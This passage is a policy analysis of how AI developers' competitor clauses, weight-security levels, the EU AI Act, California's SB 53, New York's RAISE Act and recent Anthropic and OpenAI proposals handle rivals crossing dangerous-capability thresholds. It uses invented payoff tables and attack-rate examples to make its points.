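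Suppose two states have hackers who can defeat level 3. Companies would need level 4 unless both states joined a regime that inspectors could enforce, in which case companies might need to defend only against criminals and insiders. Governments could use such a regime to lower the cost of security without waiting for dangerous models to become public.

Public models could still matter under this approach. Anthropic wants developers to argue that stealing their weights would not make anyone "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A developer might say this is true of a thief who already has an equally good open model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would accept that argument. As with its other industry-wide recommendations, it doesn't promise to reach level 4 on its own.

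### Equal in biology, ahead elsewhere

Suppose that on tests of dangerous abilities, a company's closed model, C, scores 70 in biology, 60 in cyber and 50 in AI research. The best open-weight model scores 70, 35 and 30. Suppose also that C has crossed Google's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research.

Under Google's rule, the company could recommend less than level 2+ for the biology risk, because anyone can download an equally capable model. But C's weights would still need level 3, because C is well ahead in AI research. The company could accept less than level 3 only on other grounds, for example if other developers used weaker security for models as good as C.

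The Code does not exempt C, because C is not inferior to the open model in anything. The company must protect C's weights from insiders and outside criminals, including a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the attack. The measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, and background checks on people with access. They must stay in place until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

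The two rules begin to diverge as open models improve. The table assumes that C stays the same and no closed rival affects the result.

| Best open model (biology, cyber, AI research) | Google's provision | Commitment 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 35, 30 | Level 3 | Not exempt |
| 75, 65, 45 | Depends on whether C's 5-point lead in AI research is "meaningful" | Exempt only if overall ability decides |
| 75, 65, 50 | The company may lower the level | Exempt only if overall ability decides |
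| 75, 65, 55 | The company may lower the level | Exempt |

In the second row, C's average score is 60 and the open model's is about 62. A company that took the Code to mean overall ability could stop protecting C even though C was still better at AI research, where Google recommends its highest levels of security. The Commission could prevent this by stating that a model must be inferior to the open one in every dangerous ability before a company can stop protecting it.

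In the last row, both rules allow the company to relax its protection of C's weights. If it is training C's successor on the same servers, it should move C to different servers first.

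## Common legal obligations for all developers

People who disagree about what one developer should do often agree that governments should set the same standard for all developers. Those who favour adjusting safeguards to rivals' releases think a filter prevents little when only one developer has it, which would no longer be a problem if rivals had to have filters too. Those who favour holding firm want a standard that a careless rival can't undermine. In the invented example, a law that made both companies guard their models would prevent 2.6 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.2 if only M were guarded.

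AI company leaders make a similar argument about slowing down. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) relays an interview in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that AI companies want to slow down. But he thinks any company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology to those that don't.

### What a penalty changes

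Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between strong and weak safeguards. The table shows invented yearly profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| Safeguards | No penalty | Penalty of 4 for weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A strong, B weak | 6, 13 | 6, 9 |
| A weak, B strong | 13, 6 | 9, 6 |
| Both weak | 8, 8 | 4, 4 |

Without a penalty, A earns more with weak safeguards whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B's safeguards are strong, and 8 instead of 6 if they are weak. B is in the same position, so both choose weak safeguards and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if both chose strong ones. With the penalty, A earns more with strong safeguards whatever B does: 10 instead of 9 if B's safeguards are strong, and 6 instead of 4 if they are weak.

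The expected penalty has to be larger than 3 ($300 million), the most that either developer can gain by weakening its safeguards. If regulators catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be larger than 12 ($1.2 billion).

The penalty still gives A a reason to use strong safeguards if the regulator can't reach B. B then keeps its weak safeguards, and A earns 6 with strong safeguards or 4 with weak ones. A can no longer gain by citing B, but it earns 6 instead of the 8 it would earn without the law. In the earlier example, the public faces 2.8 successful attacks a year instead of 3.0, still far more than the 0.4 it would face if the law covered both developers.

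### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a common standard now in force. A company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the European market must assess and mitigate that risk, wherever the company is based. The Act exempts many open-source models from its lighter duties, but not those with systemic risk. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

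The EU AI Act makes no exception for developers whose rivals are careless, but other companies' models can affect which models it covers. It applies to models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones, so a model could in principle stop qualifying as more capable models appear. This is less likely because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations qualifies. A company can contest the presumption for its own model, and the European Commission can change the figure.

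A signatory of the Commission's Code of Practice may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than a model whose weights are public. The Code does not otherwise expressly permit signatories to do less because a rival does less.

The Code does allow one useful kind of comparison. A signatory can skip some work, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can belong to another company, but it has to meet three conditions:

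- It was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison.
- The signatory has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must pass the Code's benchmark comparison. It also must not create materially different ways for harm to happen, or have weaker safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

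The company that made M could not use its rival's unguarded model as the reference. The rival released that model in April 2026 and never took it through the Code's assessment, and the model's lack of safeguards is a reasonable ground for thinking its risks unacceptable. A reference model therefore saves the company work only if it is safe.

The standard can vary between signatories, because each writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could try to account for a rival's model in those criteria by arguing that its own model adds little to the risk the rival's already poses. The Commission's AI Office would then have to decide whether that argument was compatible with the company's duty to mitigate the risk from its own model. Companies can also comply without signing the Code, as Meta chose to do in 2025.

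### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds and safeguards. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be.

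SB 53 therefore holds each developer to its own framework, including any competitor clause. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under its 2025 clause and met every condition, it would comply with its framework and therefore the law. But SB 53 makes those conditions enforceable. OpenAI would risk a penalty if it skipped the public acknowledgement or made a materially misleading statement about the risk.

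In the payoff table, enforcing a competitor clause amounts to waiving the penalty when both developers have weak safeguards, so each earns 8 instead of 4. A still prefers strong safeguards if B's are strong (10 versus 9), but prefers weak ones if B's are weak (8 versus 6). Strong safeguards at both developers can therefore last, but so can weak ones, depending on what each developer expects the other to do. One careless developer outside the law could be enough to make the rest weaken their safeguards.

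SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter about rivals' models. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that information is already available because it is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. Anthropic's 2023 policy made the same distinction. However, the definition affects which risks a framework must address, and the developer still chooses how well to guard against them.

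A developer can also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives the public better information about each relaxation, but it also encourages developers to promise less, because a firm commitment is easier to violate than a vague one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far too little to change the choices in the payoff table.

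The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a common standard, though courts might have had to decide whether a risk was more reasonable because a rival's model already posed it. Legislators later removed the prohibition. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now relies on each developer's own framework, as SB 53 does. It differs from SB 53 mainly in oversight and in how quickly developers must report incidents.

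### Federal control over releases

The US government has intervened more forcefully than either state, but without a published standard. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the order to require testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks.

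That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis from October calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer can't tell from such case-by-case decisions whether officials would be more lenient because a rival's model was already available, or whether they would hold the rival to the same standard.

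### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for the same four risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and the unredacted report.

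Anthropic offers several options for stopping dangerous models. In one, a government agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation showed that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, prohibit new releases until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court, and the agency would hold all covered models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards".

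This proposal contains no competitor clause. If a rival had already crossed a capability threshold, the agency would still ask whether each company's own safeguards were good enough. A company that released a model with materially weaker safeguards than its own earlier, comparable model would also have to publish a new system card, a document on the model's tests and risks, even if a rival had no such safeguards.

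However, evaluators could still compare a model with rivals' models when deciding whether its risk is "significant". An evaluator might decide that M poses no significant risk because it adds only 0.2 successful attacks a year to an existing 2.8. Under one option, the agency could act only on the developer's or evaluator's findings, so it would have to accept that reasoning even if it disagreed. Legislators could prevent this by requiring assessors to measure a model's risk without subtracting what rivals' models already make possible.

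### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and "pacing the frontier". Together they would give the government much more power than Anthropic's June framework would, because the government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

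The fifth principle is the most relevant to capability thresholds. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a qualified agency would block models that reached certain thresholds without matching safety and security. In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its model safer, while a limit on computing power only slows the company down. Parekh thinks the principles together come close to a licence to train.

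Under this rule, a developer would still need safeguards that matched its model's abilities, even if its rivals had already crossed the threshold. The rivals would need such safeguards too, and the agency could stop them from training a more dangerous successor. That would answer much of Anthropic's argument against one developer halting alone, at least for rivals the agency could regulate.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A company that waited alone would lose that time to its rivals, whereas a common rule would delay everyone. But a statute would have to define the baseline for "more capable". If the baseline were the best model on the market, a rival's release could exempt the next company from waiting. Using the company's own previous model as the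 baseline would avoid this.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

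OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. Two companies can compare their scores directly only if they use the same text and split it into tokens the same way.

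A shared measure could make it harder for a company to exaggerate its rivals' progress. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in general, not whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Newsroom America reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, thinks perplexity does not track a model's full range of capabilities and that companies could game it. Companies might also put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks, which could make their models more dangerous without crossing a limit defined by perplexity. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, which would reduce this problem.

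OpenAI's proposal does not treat a rival crossing a limit as a reason to raise it, but it does treat growth in human abilities as one. This could still let limits rise with AI progress. If people count as more able because they have better AI tools, each new model could help justify a higher limit for the next. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a developer would also need to show sufficient safeguards, but human ability does need to be defined so that AI progress alone can't raise it.

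Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Without a penalty, the payoffs are those in the table's "No penalty" column, where each developer gains 3 by being the only one to break the agreement. OpenAI had been somewhat more specific about institutions in September, when its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for linked national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting.

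### Permission to agree

Companies that jointly promise to delay products may run into antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, because the promise could look like an agreement to limit supply. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would let companies cooperate but would not set a standard. If rivals had already crossed a threshold, companies could use the exemption to agree on safeguards for models at that level, but they could not force a rival to join.

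Competitors could also use such talks to agree on weak safeguards or to protect their profits. A narrow exemption could limit this danger by covering only specified safety measures and requiring companies to publish what they agree to. A law that sets the safeguards directly makes these agreements unnecessary.

| Rule or proposal | Can a developer do less because rivals have already crossed? |
|---|---|
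| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not in general, apart from the exemption for inferior weights |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, if its own framework allows it |
| US release controls | Officials decide case by case |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No, though an evaluator might consider rivals when judging "significant" risk |
| Amodei, November 2026 | No, and the agency could block the rivals' next models too |
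| OpenAI, November 2026 | No, but nothing happens to a developer that does |
| Banks–Schiff exemption | Companies may agree on an answer, but none has to |

A common standard can still be weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill drafted by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's framework. Amodei likewise wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

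He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations. Without that provision, a company could drop any safeguard that the regulations didn't require. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the proposal approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Congress may be more willing to act from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects they could pass a bill but may meet resistance from the White House.

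### Developers outside the law

Critics point out that national law cannot control open weights or foreign developers. This is largely true of weights that are already public. A government can at most regulate the companies that host them and stop developers within its reach from publishing more dangerous models.

The EU applies its AI Act to any company, foreign or not, that puts a model on the European market. A foreign developer that wants European customers has a reason to comply, because it could lose access to them. But regulators have little power over a developer that publishes its weights for free and has no office, staff or revenue in Europe.

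The objection is a reason to expect less from a law, but it doesn't justify letting domestic companies drop their safeguards. The law still prevents some harm, as in the payoff example with B out of reach. If a filter has become pointless because everyone has an equivalent open model, legislators could allow a narrow exception modelled on the one in Commitment 6.

Governments can also reduce harm from models they don't control. The second half of Anthropic's June framework recommends preparing for biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", for example with disease surveillance, stockpiles and better-protected infrastructure. In the invented example, halving the success rate of every attack would cut successful attacks using the rival's unguarded model from 2.8 to 1.4, a far larger reduction than any filter on M could achieve. Anthropic warns that these measures take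 years to build, so governments can't wait until a crisis to start.

### Advantages for large companies

Rules on AI may also protect the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. Compliance also costs a small company a larger share of its revenue.

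Amodei has an interest in the outcome, which is a good reason for others to write the details, but it doesn't show that his November principles are wrong. The principles would have a public agency decide, not Anthropic. They give government testers more power than Anthropic's June framework did, and they would constrain the leading developer first.

Legislators can also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does and Anthropic proposes, but this conflicts with the aim of a common standard. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would fall outside Anthropic's proposal even if it published the weights of a model as dangerous as M. Other developers could then cite that model to justify loosening their own thresholds. A better exemption would depend on what a model can do, so that a small company would be exempt only until its model became dangerous. Anthropic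 suggests moving towards a capability-based threshold over time, though this would require a way to measure capability that small companies can afford.

### Rules that go out of date

A compute limit that seems sensible in 2026 may be useless by 2028. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and better methods cut this by two-thirds each year. After two years, the same model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and a law that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ would not apply to it.

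Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Regular revision keeps the law useful but gives companies repeated chances to argue that the standard should be relaxed because others have breached it. A statute could allow officials to relax a requirement when defences improve or a safeguard proves ineffective, but forbid them from doing so merely because a developer has ignored it.

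In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, raises a more basic problem with capability thresholds. He thinks the science of assessing risk is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests. But to slow progress, he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

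A limit on computing power would be easier to measure than a capability threshold, and a company couldn't escape it by arguing that its model added little risk. But the limit would apply equally to careful and careless research, and it wouldn't specify which safeguards a finished model needs. A government could use both, limiting computing power to control the pace of research and using capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a release requires.

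### Whether one country's rules are enough

Lifland's strongest disagreement with Amodei is about China. He thinks making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. The United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

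His estimates suggest that Amodei's speed limit would help only modestly. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain forecasting model. Even a delay of this size could use up much of the American lead in cyber ability if the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by four to seven months in that field and China keeps its pace.

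*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. If half of China's progress came from copying, slowing American research would slow China considerably. If nearly all of it came from China's own research, the American lead would shrink almost as fast as the United States slowed down.

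Amodei would rather protect the lead and use some of it to make AI safer. He supports export controls on chips and limited cooperation with China on safety, and thinks American companies can take reasonable precautions without losing their lead. Mowshowitz agrees. Their disagreement with Lifland is therefore mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Domestic law and a protected lead might provide an extra year or two for that work, but they can't provide a decade.

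This objection applies mainly to rules that slow development. A requirement to filter weapons questions takes little time from research, so a country can impose it without an agreement with China. Foreign models limit how much misuse the filter prevents, but they don't make domestic accidents less likely or less harmful.

### What a common standard would leave unsolved

Uniform law would remove most of the commercial reason for a competitor clause among the companies it covers. A developer could no longer win customers by weakening its safeguards below the common standard, so its rivals would not need to weaken theirs in response. Developers would also no longer have to judge whether a rival had crossed a threshold. A regulator with the power to inspect both companies could judge this much more accurately, though it would have the same trouble measuring dangerous abilities.

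Legislators who imposed common obligations on all developers would still have to decide how strict to make them. If they set the standard at the level of the least careful large developer, the obligations would be equal but the public would be no safer. They would also have to choose between limiting total risk and limiting the risk each model adds, and companies would lobby for whichever cost them less.

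Equal obligations would not limit total risk unless the law also tightened each developer's limit as new developers entered the field, or restricted how many developers could train the most dangerous models.
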